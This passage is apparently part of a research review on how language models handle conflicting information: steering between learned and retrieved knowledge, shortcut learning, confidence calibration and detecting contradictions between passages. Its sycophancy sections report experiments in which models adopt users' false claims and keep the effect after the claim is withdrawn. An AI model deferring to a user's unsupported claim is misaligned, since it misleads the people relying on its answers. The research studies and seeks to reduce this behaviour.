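The steering in Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, concerns a different choice, between a passage and what the model learned in training. The researchers first gave a model a question by itself, such as "What is the capital of France?", then the same question after a false statement that the capital is Lyon. They used questions that the model answered correctly alone but wrongly after the false statement. The difference between the average activations in the two cases is the steering direction:

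direction = average activation (question alone) − average activation (false statement and question)

new activation = old activation + α × direction

The researchers make this change in one layer, at the last token of the input. A positive α should push the model towards its parametric knowledge, and a negative α towards the passage. Steering worked in both directions in all four models on NQ-Swap, a set of questions with altered passages. The table shows how often each model gave only the learned answer or only the passage's answer, before and after steering towards that answer.

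| Model | Learned answer | Passage's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7% → 56.8% | 49.4% → 55.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.5% → 54.6% | 36.7% → 56.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32.8% → 80.9% | 52.6% → 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.2% → 59.0% | 45.8% → 60.2% |

Steering also harmed answers when there was no conflict. On questions the model had answered correctly without a passage, steering towards parametric knowledge reduced accuracy from 100% to between 80.8% and 98.0%, depending on the dataset. Steering towards the passage reduced it to between 85.5% and 91.7%. Leaving the steering on permanently could therefore lose more correct answers than it gained if conflicts were rare.

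Lou and colleagues also applied the direction to more realistic tasks without recalculating it. The largest gains were on RGB, a retrieval test, where Llama's score rose from 62% to 82%. But the documents in RGB are deliberately false and a model earns points for repeating them, so the gain doesn't mean that the answers became more accurate. The four models gained 1.1 to 2.5 points on CRAG, whose passages can be outdated or irrelevant, and 1.0 to 2.2 on LongMemEval, which asks about earlier conversations. The paper also attributes corrected examples from these tasks to a positive α, which by its own definition favours parametric knowledge, so it isn't clear which change produced the gains.

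Either the retrieved page or the learned answer may be outdated, so someone still has to decide which source to favour. Steering also offers no way to choose between an old page and a new one when the model receives both.

### Two rules with the same score

In *Shortcut Before Circuit*, Liao and Liang (2026) asked whether a model's training data determine which cue it uses to resolve a conflict. They trained models with 26 million parameters on an artificial language. Each document contains 45 to 55 statements that assign a value to an attribute of some entity, followed by a question about one of them. The values change from document to document, so the models can't memorise the answers.

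In each training document, the old value of the fact appears several times, and then the new value appears once. In the refund example, a document might contain "30 days, 30 days, 30 days, 14 days" among statements about other shops. The correct answer is 14 days. Choosing the most recent value and choosing the least repeated value give the same answer in every training document, so a model can learn either rule, or a mixture, without making more mistakes.

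The researchers used five settings for the number of old copies, from 3 to 16, and five for the distance between the update and the question. They trained three models for each of the 25 combinations, with different random seeds. All 75 models answered at least 99.9% of the test questions correctly.

To find out what the models had learned, Liao and Liang edited the test documents. They kept the first copy of the old value and changed the others to the new value, which turns the example into "30 days, 14 days, 14 days, 14 days". The correct answer is still 14 days, and the document's length and the position of the last update stay the same. But the least repeated value is now 30 days. They then compared the model's log odds before and after the edit:

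Δ = ln(P(30 days) ÷ P(14 days)) after the edit − ln(P(30 days) ÷ P(14 days)) before it

A positive Δ means that repetition counts against a value, as the "least repeated" rule implies, while a negative Δ means that it counts in the value's favour. A model that relied only on order should show no consistent change. For each model, the researchers report the percentage of 400 documents with a positive Δ.

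Models trained with the same settings often gave very different results. In 13 of the 25 combinations, the highest and lowest of the three percentages were more than 30 points apart. The largest gap was with three old copies and a typical distance of eight statements, where the three models scored 9.8%, 47.7% and 97.7%. The first model almost always chose the repeated value, while the third almost never did. The sampling error with 400 documents is about 2.5 points, so testing one of these models on more documents would not have revealed this variation.

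Some results did hold across training runs. The average percentage rose from 48% with three old copies to 96% with twelve, then fell to 88% with sixteen. The models also learned to find the right entity and attribute in a few hundred training steps with twelve or sixteen copies, but took between about 4,200 and 6,100 steps on average with three.

Before that point, some models used the shortcut in the paper's title and copied the value at a fixed distance from the end of the document. This shortcut is right a third of the time if the question comes one, two or three statements after the update, and models spent thousands of steps near that score. In 32 of the 75 runs, fewer than 20% of documents had a positive Δ at the last check before the model formed the circuit, the set of components that looks up the right entity and attribute. The models weren't yet looking up the fact in question,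 even though this result looks like a clear preference for repeated values.

Checking that the circuit has formed isn't enough either. One model could look up facts perfectly by step 5,000, but its percentage was only 34% at step 10,000 and rose to 86% at step 12,000, while accuracy stayed at 100% throughout. Liao and Liang therefore recommend training several models for each condition, checking that they have learned the task, and not relying on a single point in training.

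A benchmark score has the same weakness if the current value is always both the newest and the rarest. A model with a near-perfect score might go back to the old refund period once several pages repeat the new one. A better test would include cases where these cues disagree, like the benchmark described earlier that varied the number of documents behind each valid answer. The results also suggest caution when comparing published models, because each usually comes from a single training run. A difference between Llama and Qwen in how they respond to repetition may therefore be due to chance. How much this matters in practice is uncertain, because ordinary text includes documents where the newest value is not the rarest, and a model could learn from these which rule to follow.

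### Access and larger models

Probes and steering require access to a model's activations. The developer has this access, and anyone can get it for open-weight models, but a customer who uses a commercial model over the internet normally can't read or change the activations. Guo and colleagues' method of changing attention also requires labelled examples and a program that recognises updates. The edit in *Shortcut Before Circuit* is easier to apply elsewhere because it needs only the input text and the probabilities of two answers, and some commercial services provide those probabilities.

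Most of the internal measurements come from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Lou and colleagues found that their direction had a similar effect in most tests on four larger open models, but Yang and colleagues did not steer any model above 20 billion parameters. The attention results differ between Qwen and Llama models of about the same size, so there is little reason to assume they hold for a commercial model many times larger.

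Behavioural tests give some indication of whether stale binding persists. Guo and colleagues replaced a value 256 times in a long conversation, then asked for the current one. GPT-4o gave an old value in 32 of 36 cases even when it could reason briefly, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right every time. Newer reasoning models seem to handle simple updates well.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 do worse when they have to work out the current state from a long history. They read logs of 2,048 operations, many of which moved items between 16 slots, and had to say which item was in a given slot. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 9 of 40 cases and Opus 4.8 in 18, though Opus ran out of space for its answer in nine others. Both answered all 40 questions correctly when given the final state directly. These failures may have a different cause from stale binding in small models, because one mistake in a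 long chain of operations is enough to make the answer wrong.

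## Experiments on who makes the claim: sycophancy and deference to context

Suppose a shop has cut its return period from 30 days to 14. One customer writes to the shop's assistant, "I have 30 days to return this, don't I?", and the assistant agrees. Another customer asks how long the period is, and the assistant says 30 days because it retrieved an old page. Agreeing with the first customer's mistaken claim is factual sycophancy. The remedy for the second error depends on whether following an old page is the same fault. Training an assistant to resist its users' claims may not help it resist old pages, and could make it less willing to accept new pages.

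### The approval account

The usual explanation of sycophancy is that chat models learn it in the final stage of training. People compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a second network, the preference model, to predict these judgements, then adjust the chat model so that its answers score highly. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) credits Sharma et al. (2023) with the finding that both people and preference models give higher ratings to answers that affirm the user. If raters reward agreement even when the user is wrong, training will teach the model to agree.

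This account doesn't explain why a model would follow an old web page, whose publisher never rated its answers. Shapira and colleagues propose a broader explanation, in-context updating, which means revising an answer because of information supplied in the context. Their argument has four premises:

1. Models adopt the same false claim when it comes from someone other than the user.
2. They adopt it more often when it appears better supported, even if the user disagrees.
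3. They follow the user about as often when the user will never see the answer.
4. Some of the parameters behind deference to the user also support updating on other sources.

They conclude that factual sycophancy is a failure of in-context updating, in which the model gives a user's unsupported claim more weight than it deserves. They judge an update by the evidence available when the model answers, not by whether the new answer is right. By this standard, a model that follows a textbook with a misprint has updated reasonably, although its answer is wrong.

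### The same claim from different sources

Shapira and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna. They took multiple-choice questions that the models had answered correctly, added a sentence endorsing a wrong option and varied where it came from: the user ("I believe the answer is..."), a friend of the user, a professor, a textbook, several independent sources or a lookup tool that the model had called. The wrong option was always the one that another model, Llama 3.3 70B, ranked most plausible.

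Models followed every type of source at least some of the time. Credible sources changed the models' answers far more often than the user did, and the lookup tool was especially influential. Most models responded nearly as strongly when the user reported the tool's result, so the apparent quality of the evidence mattered more than how it reached the model. In another test, where the user and a source endorsed different wrong options, models that changed their answer usually sided with the more credible source, often by a large margin.

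The researchers also described a source as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, and models followed it more often as the figure rose. The odds calculation from the first section shows how much they should have. The questions have ten options, so if a source's errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong ones, its evidence for the option it names, compared with any other option, has this weight:

weight = accuracy ÷ ((1 − accuracy) ÷ 9)

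The three accuracy rates give weights of 2.25, 9 and 81. A model with odds of 20 to 1 for its own answer should therefore keep it against the two weaker sources but give it up for the strongest. The real weights are probably smaller, because the researchers chose the most tempting mistakes, which are the ones fallible sources tend to make. Even so, a model can reasonably accept an error from a source that is 90% accurate, but usually not from a user who offers no evidence.

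An unsupported claim changed answers more often when it came from the user than when it came from a friend or another person. This is consistent with the approval account, since models may have learned to please users in particular. But they may also discount hearsay, because "a friend thought the answer was C" is weaker evidence than a direct statement. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

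### When the user can't see the answer

Shapira and colleagues tested whether models defer less to a user's false claim when the user won't see the answer, as people seeking approval often do. They told each model either that the user would see its answer and might reply, or that only an independent grader would see it. In both conditions, the instructions said that only factual correctness counted towards the score. The false claim shifted answers by a similar amount in both.

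The models might have ignored the instructions, so the researchers added a side task. In one version, choosing RELAY earned a model 0.8 points if the user received the response and nothing if not, while choosing SAFE earned 0.4 points either way. The best choice depended on who would see the response. The researchers also asked separate questions to check whether the models understood who would see it.

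This is good evidence against the version of the approval account in which the model adjusts its answers to its audience. It is much weaker evidence against the version based on training, because approval training could have given a model a fixed tendency to agree with first-person claims, which a sentence about a private grader wouldn't remove. The models in both conditions were also told that approval didn't affect their score, so even a model that pursued approval for points had no reason to flatter the user in either condition.

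A better test would compare a model before and after training on human preferences, attributing the same false claim to the user in some prompts and to other people in others. If the training increased only the user's influence, that would support the approval account. If it increased everyone's influence equally, the training would have made the model more responsive to context in general.

### Resistance to users and resistance to corrections

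If deference to users is part of a general tendency, models that resist their users should also be slower to accept good corrections. To check this, Shapira and colleagues devoted half of their test to questions that each model had answered wrongly, with the user or a credible source endorsing the right answer.

Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21% of cases and a credible source's in 27%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Opus looks much less sycophantic, but it also distinguishes less between the user and the credible source. Its odds of adopting a suggestion were about 1.4 times as high when the suggestion came from the credible source, compared with roughly 14 times as high for Sonnet. These percentages combine true and false suggestions, so they don't show how many useful corrections Opus turned down.

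Opus may also be less likely to change its answers, whoever makes the suggestion. The researchers therefore changed the behaviour of one model at a time, using system prompts that warned against agreeing with the user and, for two open-weight models, activation steering. The prompts mentioned only the user, yet the models also adopted the credible source's suggestions less often. The two declines had a correlation of 0.87 for the commercial models and 0.90 for the open-weight ones. A developer who adds such a warning to a shop's assistant should check that it still accepts the new refund page.

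### Removing the parameters behind deference

The link between the two behaviours could still be a coincidence of how they respond to prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore removed parameters from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, selecting them with 512 examples per model in which it gave in to an unsupported user. For each parameter *w*, they estimated how much less likely these answers would become without it:

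removal score = average of (−*w* × ∂ℓ/∂*w*)

Here ℓ is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability, and ∂ℓ/∂*w* is how fast ℓ changes as *w* changes. A high score means that setting *w* to zero should suppress the sycophantic answer. The researchers left unchanged whichever of the billions of parameters mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, then set 1,000 of the others to zero.

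On new questions with the same wording, Llama gave in to the user 37.5% of the time, down from 57.4%, and Qwen 29.4%, down from 51.3%. Removing 1,000 random parameters of similar size from the same parts of the network had almost no effect. Scores on most general tests changed by less than four points.

The selection examples involved no outside sources, but the models also became less responsive to reliable ones. The table shows how much a claim raised the log odds of the answer it supported, before and after removal.

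| Claim | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| False, from the user | 5.59 → 3.63 | 16.37 → 9.42 |
| Correct, from the user | 5.91 → 2.95 | 19.06 → 13.29 |
| False, from a reliable source | 6.49 → 3.88 | 24.97 → 15.91 |
| Correct, from a reliable source | 6.14 → 2.86 | 24.86 → 18.72 |

In Llama, a user's false claim multiplied the odds of the endorsed answer by about 270 (*e* to the power of 5.59) before removal and by about 38 after. That is a 35% fall on the log scale, but the effect of correct claims from reliable sources fell by 53%. In Qwen, the effect of users' false claims fell by 42%, and that of correct claims from reliable sources by 25%. The loss of useful updating therefore varies between models, and Qwen's results suggest that deference to users' false claims can be partly separated from useful updating.

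The researchers then selected parameters again, using only claims from reliable sources. In Llama, 38.8% of the new selection matched the original, and in Qwen 30.2% did. When they repeated the original selection with different examples, 84.7% and 69.9% matched. When they based the selection on recalling facts without any added claim, 1% or less matched. The two behaviours therefore share some of their mechanisms, but probably not most of them.

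The role of the shared parameters is less clear. Almost all the prompts asked for a letter and many named a particular option, so some of these parameters may favour whichever option the prompt mentions. A control that mentions an option without endorsing it would help test this. Removing the parameters also had no consistent effect on other behaviour called sycophancy, such as overpraising a user's poem or validating their moral views.

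Shared parameters are compatible with the approval account, because training on human preferences could have taken a general ability to use context and made it more sensitive to the user's words. Shapira and colleagues present their work as a refinement of the earlier research, and their evidence is about how the behaviour works now rather than where it came from.

### Giving way because of uncertainty

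People also accept suggestions because they aren't sure of their own answer. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, tested this in seven models, including GPT-5.4. They asked each medical or business question up to 100 times and measured how much the answers varied, using entropy:

*H* = −Σ p(*a*) × log₂ p(*a*)

Here p(*a*) is the share of runs in which the model chose answer *a*. The entropy is 0 if the answer never changes, about 0.47 if the model gives one answer 90 times and another 10 times, and 1 if it gives two answers equally often. The researchers then gave the model a shorter list of options, let it choose, and suggested a new wrong option. The table shows how often, on average, the seven models switched to the suggested option.

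| Questions | All | Entropy of 0 | Entropy above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 31.3% | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Medical treatment | 26.6% | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Economics | 12.6% | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 19.2% | 16.2% | 29.9% |

Uncertainty made some models much more likely to switch their answers. Llama 3.3 70B switched its answer on 7.0% of the economics questions it had answered consistently and 77.2% of those it hadn't. For others, such as Olmo 3.1 32B on business questions, uncertainty made no difference. Ordinary tests overestimate sycophancy because they count uncertain cases, as Guo and colleagues argue, but only by two to three percentage points on average, because the models answered most questions consistently.

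The researchers define switching at an entropy of 0 as "pure sycophancy" and attribute it to training on human feedback, though they acknowledge that they did not compare models before and after this training. The suggestion was neutral ("Consider this alternative option"), so the user hadn't expressed any belief for the model to flatter. The prompt also asked the model to re-evaluate, which could itself make a consistent model doubt its answer. Models generally switched more often when the suggestion was attributed to an attending physician or senior economists, which fits the results on credible sources.

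Uncertainty may better explain many errors about obscure facts. A model that never learned a small shop's refund period has no competing answer, so it will tend to accept whatever figure it reads. It may also accept wrong figures as readily as correct ones. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models in an earlier study, *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*. They offered new suggestions to models that had correctly answered "None of the above" to a medical question. When the models gave up that answer, they often adopted correct and incorrect suggestions at nearly the same rate.

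### After the user withdraws a false claim

If a model had agreed only to please the user, it should return to its original answer once the user says the claim was wrong. Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, tested this with seven open-weight models and two sets of 500 questions, which makes 14 combinations. The user argued for a wrong answer three times with increasing force, then took it back or asked the model to ignore it. The remaining influence is the difference between two probabilities:

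residue = P(wrong answer | after withdrawal) − P(wrong answer | no pressure)

After models were asked to ignore the earlier pressure, the average residue was 30.3 percentage points. Models recovered in only two of the 14 combinations by a strict standard that also covered accuracy and how they spread probability over the options. An admission by the user ("I was wrong earlier") did no better, and asking the model to verify its answer worked in three combinations. Replacing the conversation with a neutral summary worked in 11, and deleting it worked in all 14.

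Deletion is almost guaranteed to succeed, because it leaves the model with practically the same prompt as in the test without pressure. Shnaidman's strict standard also counts some good outcomes as failures, because it treats any change of more than 2.5 points in either direction as incomplete recovery. On one set, for example, Llama 3.1 8B gave the wrong answer a lower probability after the reset than it did without any pressure. The large average residue is stronger evidence that withdrawing a claim doesn't cancel its effect.

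Another comparison shows how much of that effect depends on a user insisting. Every conversation ended with the same request to ignore what came before and answer only from facts.

| What the model read before the request | Probability of the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.9% |
| "Some people mention" the wrong answer | 26.5% |
| A statement that the answer is unsupported or incorrect | 17.3% |
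| A quoted claim that shouldn't count as evidence | 14.7% |
| Three rounds of pressure from the user | 40.4% |

A single neutral mention produced more than half of the residue that pressure did. Calling the answer incorrect also raised its probability, as adding an "unrelated" name to a document did in an earlier experiment. The additional effect of pressure isn't all due to the user's role, because the user repeated the claim three times and the model's own replies remained in the conversation. Shnaidman notes that the model may have been staying consistent with those replies. Testing three web pages that make the same claims and later correct them would show whether documents leave a similar residue.

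When Shnaidman added a block of trusted evidence without deleting any of the conversation, accuracy rose from 36.8% to 92.9%, overcoming most of the effect. He took this evidence from the test's reference answers, so the gain shows what a perfect source could achieve rather than what a search engine would find. For a shop's assistant, the results suggest that removing the old policy from the context is safer than telling the model to ignore it.

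### Mistaken questions that find agreeing documents

A user's mistake can also affect the answer by changing what the search retrieves. Someone who asks "How does shark cartilage stop tumors?" will tend to get pages that discuss cartilage as a cancer treatment, because similarity search favours passages worded like the question. The model then reads the user's false belief twice, once in the question and once in a document that appears to confirm it. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Relevance*, studied this problem with 3,610 questions that GPT-4o had rewritten to include a distraction or a mistake. Their example of a false belief is outdated: "Steve Jobs still runs Apple today, who's the CEO?"

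With a standard search system and Qwen3-8B as the answering model, accuracy fell from 45.8% on the original questions to 39.5% on the rewritten ones. The search may account for only part of this drop, because the model also read the rewritten question and may have followed the false belief in it. A third of the rewritten questions contained no false belief, only an irrelevant sentence on a subject such as marine biology. Liu and colleagues report that, in their qualitative analysis, the search retrieved documents that reinforced the error. An experiment could separate the two effects by searching with the original question and having the model answer the rewritten one, then doing the reverse.

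Their remedy is a small network that reorders the search results, trained to favour passages that still let a model answer correctly when the question contains a mistake. Accuracy on the rewritten questions rose to 52.6%, compared with 48.0% for a conventional reranker trained on the same kind of data. When the search had found a passage with the right answer, the network ranked such a passage first 48.3% of the time, compared with 36.5% for a standard reranker. Improving the search can therefore reduce errors that start with a user's mistake, without changing how readily the model agrees with the user.

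In the refund example, a customer's question about how to use "the 30-day return period" may retrieve the old page because it contains the same phrase. Since the search selected the page partly for matching the customer's wording, the page should count for less than one found with a neutral question. An assistant that treats it as independent evidence for the customer's claim will overestimate the probability that the period is 30 days, much as it would if it counted copies of one page separately.

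### When the word "sycophancy" fits

Comparing the same question under three conditions would show how much of an error is due to the user. Suppose an assistant reads both the old and the new refund page. In this invented example, it wrongly answers 30 days in 20% of cases when the customer expresses no belief, 35% when the customer says that a friend thinks it is 30 days, and 45% when the customer believes it personally. The last figure has three parts:

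45% = 20% (the pages alone) + 15% (a claim from anyone) + 10% (the user as its source)

Calling the first 20 points sycophancy is misleading, since there was no user belief to defer to. The term is also misleading for an agent that relies on its own outdated notes, or a coding agent that follows an old instruction file over the current code. The remaining 25 points count as sycophancy if the word describes behaviour, as in Shapira and colleagues' definition, because the model moved towards the user's unsupported belief. Only the last 10 of these points depend on the user being the one who holds the belief. They are the best candidates for an effect of approval training, though they could partly arise because hearsay is weaker evidence.

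If a question presupposes an outdated fact and the model answers it wrongly, the error counts as deference to the user if the model would have answered a neutral question correctly. If the mistaken wording also changed which pages the search returned, the comparison has to use the same pages for both questions, or it will attribute a search error to deference. Developers can then choose a remedy for the largest source of error. An instruction not to flatter users would not address the 20 points that come from the pages alone. Removing the old page or telling the model the dates for which it was valid would be more likely to help.

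## Tests of whether models report a conflict or answer with confidence

Suppose a model reads both the old and the new refund page and answers only "30 days". It may have failed to detect that the pages disagree, or detected the conflict but not reported it. It may also have stated the answer with more confidence than its accuracy warrants, which can happen even when the pages agree. These failures need different remedies. For example, telling a model to mention contradictions won't help if it can't detect them.

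Researchers can probe a model's activations for a conflict, as described earlier, but they can also ask the model two questions about the same passages. The first is an ordinary question, such as "How long is the refund period?", and the second is whether the passages contradict each other. If the model answers the first with a single value and the second correctly, it can detect the conflict but may detect it only when asked.

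### Detecting a conflict on request

Hou, Pascale and colleagues (2024) tested models on both kinds of question in *WikiContradict*. They collected passages that Wikipedia's editors had marked as inconsistent and wrote 253 questions, each with two contradictory passages. For example, the number of monks who know the recipe for the liqueur Chartreuse is three in one passage and two in the other. In 36% of cases, finding the contradiction takes some reasoning. To find the number of survivors of the *Lusitania*, for instance, a reader of one passage has to subtract 1,195 deaths from the 1,959 people on board.

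The researchers graded the answers to 48 questions by hand. When GPT-4 received an ordinary question, it said the two values contradicted each other 6.3% of the time. When the researchers asked it to identify any contradiction, it found and explained one in about 88% of cases. For Llama 3 70B, the figures were 10.4% and 77%. Both models could therefore detect most of the conflicts that they failed to report.

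They also reported conflicts that didn't exist. After the researchers had edited the passages to remove the contradictions, GPT-4 confirmed that there was no conflict in only 44% of cases and made up a reason for one in the rest. It thus reported a conflict for 88% of the contradictory pairs and 56% of the consistent ones. How much such a warning is worth depends on how common conflicts are. Liu, Ning and colleagues, in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, found that up to 25% of unambiguous questions can lead to conflicting results on Google. At that rate, the probability that a warning is correct would be:

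(0.25 × 0.88) ÷ (0.25 × 0.88 + 0.75 × 0.56) = 34%

About two out of three warnings would be false alarms.

Newer models do much better. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.5 Flash a claim and a set of documents, and had it label each document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant. A claim with both supporting and contradicting documents counted as a conflict. On 2,293 items from earlier datasets, the model found 90.1% of the conflicts and wrongly reported a conflict in 2.3% of the other cases. By the same calculation, 93% of the conflicts it reported would be real.

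Researchers altered text in more than half of those items, which may make the conflicts easier to find. On real web pages about contested questions, such as whether cats understand human emotions, the false alarm rate was 16.5%, and the share of warnings that are correct would fall to 65%. That estimate rests on only 79 items without a conflict. It may also be too pessimistic, because the researchers checked 50 of the model's errors across all the datasets and attributed 28 to wrong labels, some of which were based on outdated answers.

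### What counts as a correct answer

A model's score for reporting conflicts depends on the rule for marking its answers. Hou and colleagues treat their passages as equally trustworthy, so a correct answer has to give both values, make clear that they contradict each other and show no preference. They mark an answer partially correct if it gives only one value, or gives both but prefers one. Pham and colleagues ask about people who share a name and require every value that the passages support. Cattan and colleagues vary the rule with the reason for the disagreement, and for outdated information they require the current value first.

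Liu and colleagues split an answer into separate claims and compare each claim with every document. Their first measure is the share of claims that some documents support and others contradict. The second is an average over all the claims of this ratio:

conflict ratio = contradicting documents ÷ (supporting + contradicting documents)

Lower values are better. A document that supports only part of a claim still counts as supporting it, so an answer that mentions both sides can avoid the penalty.

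The table applies these rules to the refund example, with three old pages that give 30 days and one current page that gives 14.

| Answer | Both values, no preference | Every value | Current value first | Conflict ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "30 days" | Partially correct | Wrong | Wrong | 0.25 |
| "14 days" | Partially correct | Wrong | Correct | 0.75 |
| "The pages disagree: some give 30 days, one gives 14" | Correct | Correct | Wrong | 0 |
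| "14 days, though some older pages still give 30" | Partially correct | Correct | Correct | 0 |

The conflict ratio is worse for the right answer than for the stale one, because more pages contradict the right answer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives all documents equal weight. The zeros also depend on the program keeping the sentence as one claim. If it splits the last answer into "The period is 14 days" and "Older pages give 30 days", the first part gets 0.75 again. These measures work better for contested topics than for facts that have changed.

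*Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References* (Yuan, Kong and colleagues, 2026) presents ConfRAG, a benchmark of 1,814 real questions with an average of 9.58 web paragraphs each. Explicit contradictions appear in 57.2% of the questions. Three tasks measure how well a model groups the different answers, how many of them it covers and how many of the reasons behind them it includes, rather than checking for one correct answer. The paper reports substantial gaps in performance even for GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both released in 2025. A good score would show that a model can describe a disagreement fully, which is a different skill from deciding which page is current.

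### Asking the model to look for conflicts

The simplest remedy is to tell the model that the passages may conflict. The table shows how this changed the percentage of correct answers in the two benchmarks from 2024.

| Test | Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that mentions conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia contradictions | Llama 3 70B | 10.4% | 43.8% |
| Wikipedia contradictions | Llama 2 70B | 4.2% | 22.9% |
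| Wikipedia contradictions | Mixtral 8x7B | 4.2% | 14.6% |
| Wikipedia contradictions | GPT-4 | 6.3% | 10.4% |
| People with the same name | Llama 3 70B | 83.8% | 86.1% |
| People with the same name | Qwen1.5 72B | 28.2% | 66.8% |
| People with the same name | Mixtral 8x7B | 53.7% | 64.2% |
| People with the same name | GPT-3.5 | 36.0% | 58.9% |

The request helped every model in the table, but by very different amounts. Most of Llama 3's improvement on the Wikipedia questions came from obvious contradictions, where its score rose from 13.3% to 60.0%. On contradictions that required reasoning, it rose from 5.9% to 17.6%. In the test with shared names, the second prompt also included worked examples, so part of the gain may come from showing the models how to list several answers. Llama 3 70B already listed nearly all the answers without being told to.

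Cattan and colleagues found that current models were generally accurate but often responded in a way that didn't suit the type of conflict. Prompting the models to reason about the type first improved their responses substantially, although many were still unsuitable. This seems more promising than asking models in general terms to mention disagreements, because a model can then treat an outdated refund page differently from a dispute about fasting.

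General requests for caution had little effect in a test by Liu and colleagues, in which three models wrote three-paragraph reports from contradictory web pages. With an ordinary prompt, 51% to 54% of the claims in the reports had support from some pages but contradicted others. Asking for cautious wording lowered this share by one to two percentage points. A longer list of rules, which included naming the source of each claim, raised it by two points for Qwen3-32B. The researchers suggest that the measure may partly explain these results, because a program splits "A reports X, B reports Y" into two one-sided claims.

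Feedback about specific conflicts worked better than a general instruction to consider the evidence carefully. Models answered two-option questions using ten Google results, checked their own answers for conflicts with the documents, and then answered again. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0%, compared with 86.8% under the general instruction. The other three models gained between 1.0 and 2.4 points. Having the models answer a second time without feedback would show how much of the gain comes from answering twice.

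Among the questions where the check found a conflict, Gemini corrected 74% of its 50 wrong answers and changed 2.9% of its 171 right answers to wrong ones. Liu and colleagues give one of these new errors as an example. Gemini first answered correctly that only importing and selling chewing gum are illegal in Singapore, but it changed its answer because several documents included the false claim that chewing it is illegal too. Pointing out a conflict can therefore lead a model to adopt the majority answer, which is a risk when most of the pages are old.

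### Answer formats that leave out the conflict

Some tests use instructions or answer formats that keep models from reporting a conflict. In the language experiments, GPT-5.2 almost never gave both names until the researchers removed the instruction to answer with only the full name. A multiple-choice question has the same effect if none of its options is "the documents disagree". These tests still show which value a model prefers, but a single name or letter is not evidence that the model failed to detect the conflict or was confident in its answer.

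The format of an answer can also inflate the score of a system that reports conflicts. *ConflictRAG* (2026) presents a system that labels the conflicts it finds, and uses another language model to judge the answers. The system detected conflicts with an F1 score of 88.7%, compared with 58.6% for the next best (F1 combines the share of conflicts found with the share of warnings that are correct). Its answers were also 5.3 to 6.1 points more accurate than those of the other systems. When the researchers removed the labels and had the judge mark the answers again, accuracy fell by 2.2 to 2.5 points, about 40% of that lead. They treat this as a possible bias towards structured text, but an answer that explains the disagreement may also deserve a higher score.

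Developers can make the same mistake in a finished product. If a shop's software accepts only a number of days from the model, the model can't report that the second page gives a different number. Adding fields for the source, its date and any conflicting value would let the model report the conflict without making the main answer longer.

### Confidence and accuracy

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, measure the overall mismatch as a difference:

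overconfidence = average confidence − accuracy

Suppose an assistant answers ten policy questions twice, first with only the current page and then with an old page added, and states 90% confidence every time. With only the current page, it gets all ten right, so it is 10 points underconfident. With both pages, which conflict, it gets five right, so it is 40 points overconfident. Averaged over all 20 answers, its accuracy is 75% and its overconfidence is 15 points, which obscures the large difference between the two conditions.

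Across 11 models and six sets of questions, Michael and colleagues found that the models averaged 88% confidence but 79% accuracy. Overconfidence was greatest on hard tasks, and the models were underconfident on easy science and reading questions. In one test, the models guessed the age at which a person would die and estimated the chance that their guess was within a year of the right answer. Their average estimate was 34.2%, but they were right 9.6% of the time. The researchers suggest that confidence, in models as in people, responds to difficulty less than accuracy does. If so, conflicting documents should increase overconfidence by making questions harder, but this study didn't test them.

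Models also rate an answer as more likely to be correct when it appears to be their own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) placed the same answer in either the model's turn of a conversation or the user's, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. Six open-weight models rated the answer an average of 16 to 27 points higher in their own turn, depending on how the researchers asked. This fits the earlier finding that models are harder to sway after they have answered. A customer who replies "Are you sure?" to a stale answer may therefore get unwarranted reassurance.

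The researchers propose presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for its confidence. To measure the benefit, they sorted the answers into groups by confidence and calculated:

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The error fell by 10 to 26 points on average. However, the models judged all four options of each question in turn, so three quarters of the answers they judged were wrong. Anything that lowered their confidence in every answer would have looked like an improvement. The benefit may be smaller for an assistant that is usually right, because it would more often be doubting correct answers.

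### Confidence that follows the evidence

Ordinary calibration can also hide overconfidence on particular kinds of evidence. If the assistant in the example had stated 75% confidence in all 20 cases, it would have been perfectly calibrated on average, but still 25 points too confident whenever it read both pages. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, therefore add a second requirement, evidence sensitivity. When a change in the evidence alters the model's chance of answering correctly, its confidence should change by the same amount. They call meeting both requirements evidence-state calibration.

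They trained four models to meet both requirements. For each question, they prepared several selections of the evidence, sampled ten answers for each selection and counted how many were right. They then trained the model to predict this success rate before answering. Its prediction was the probability it assigned to "answer now" instead of "seek more information". The average squared difference between the prediction and the success rate fell by 20% to 60%.

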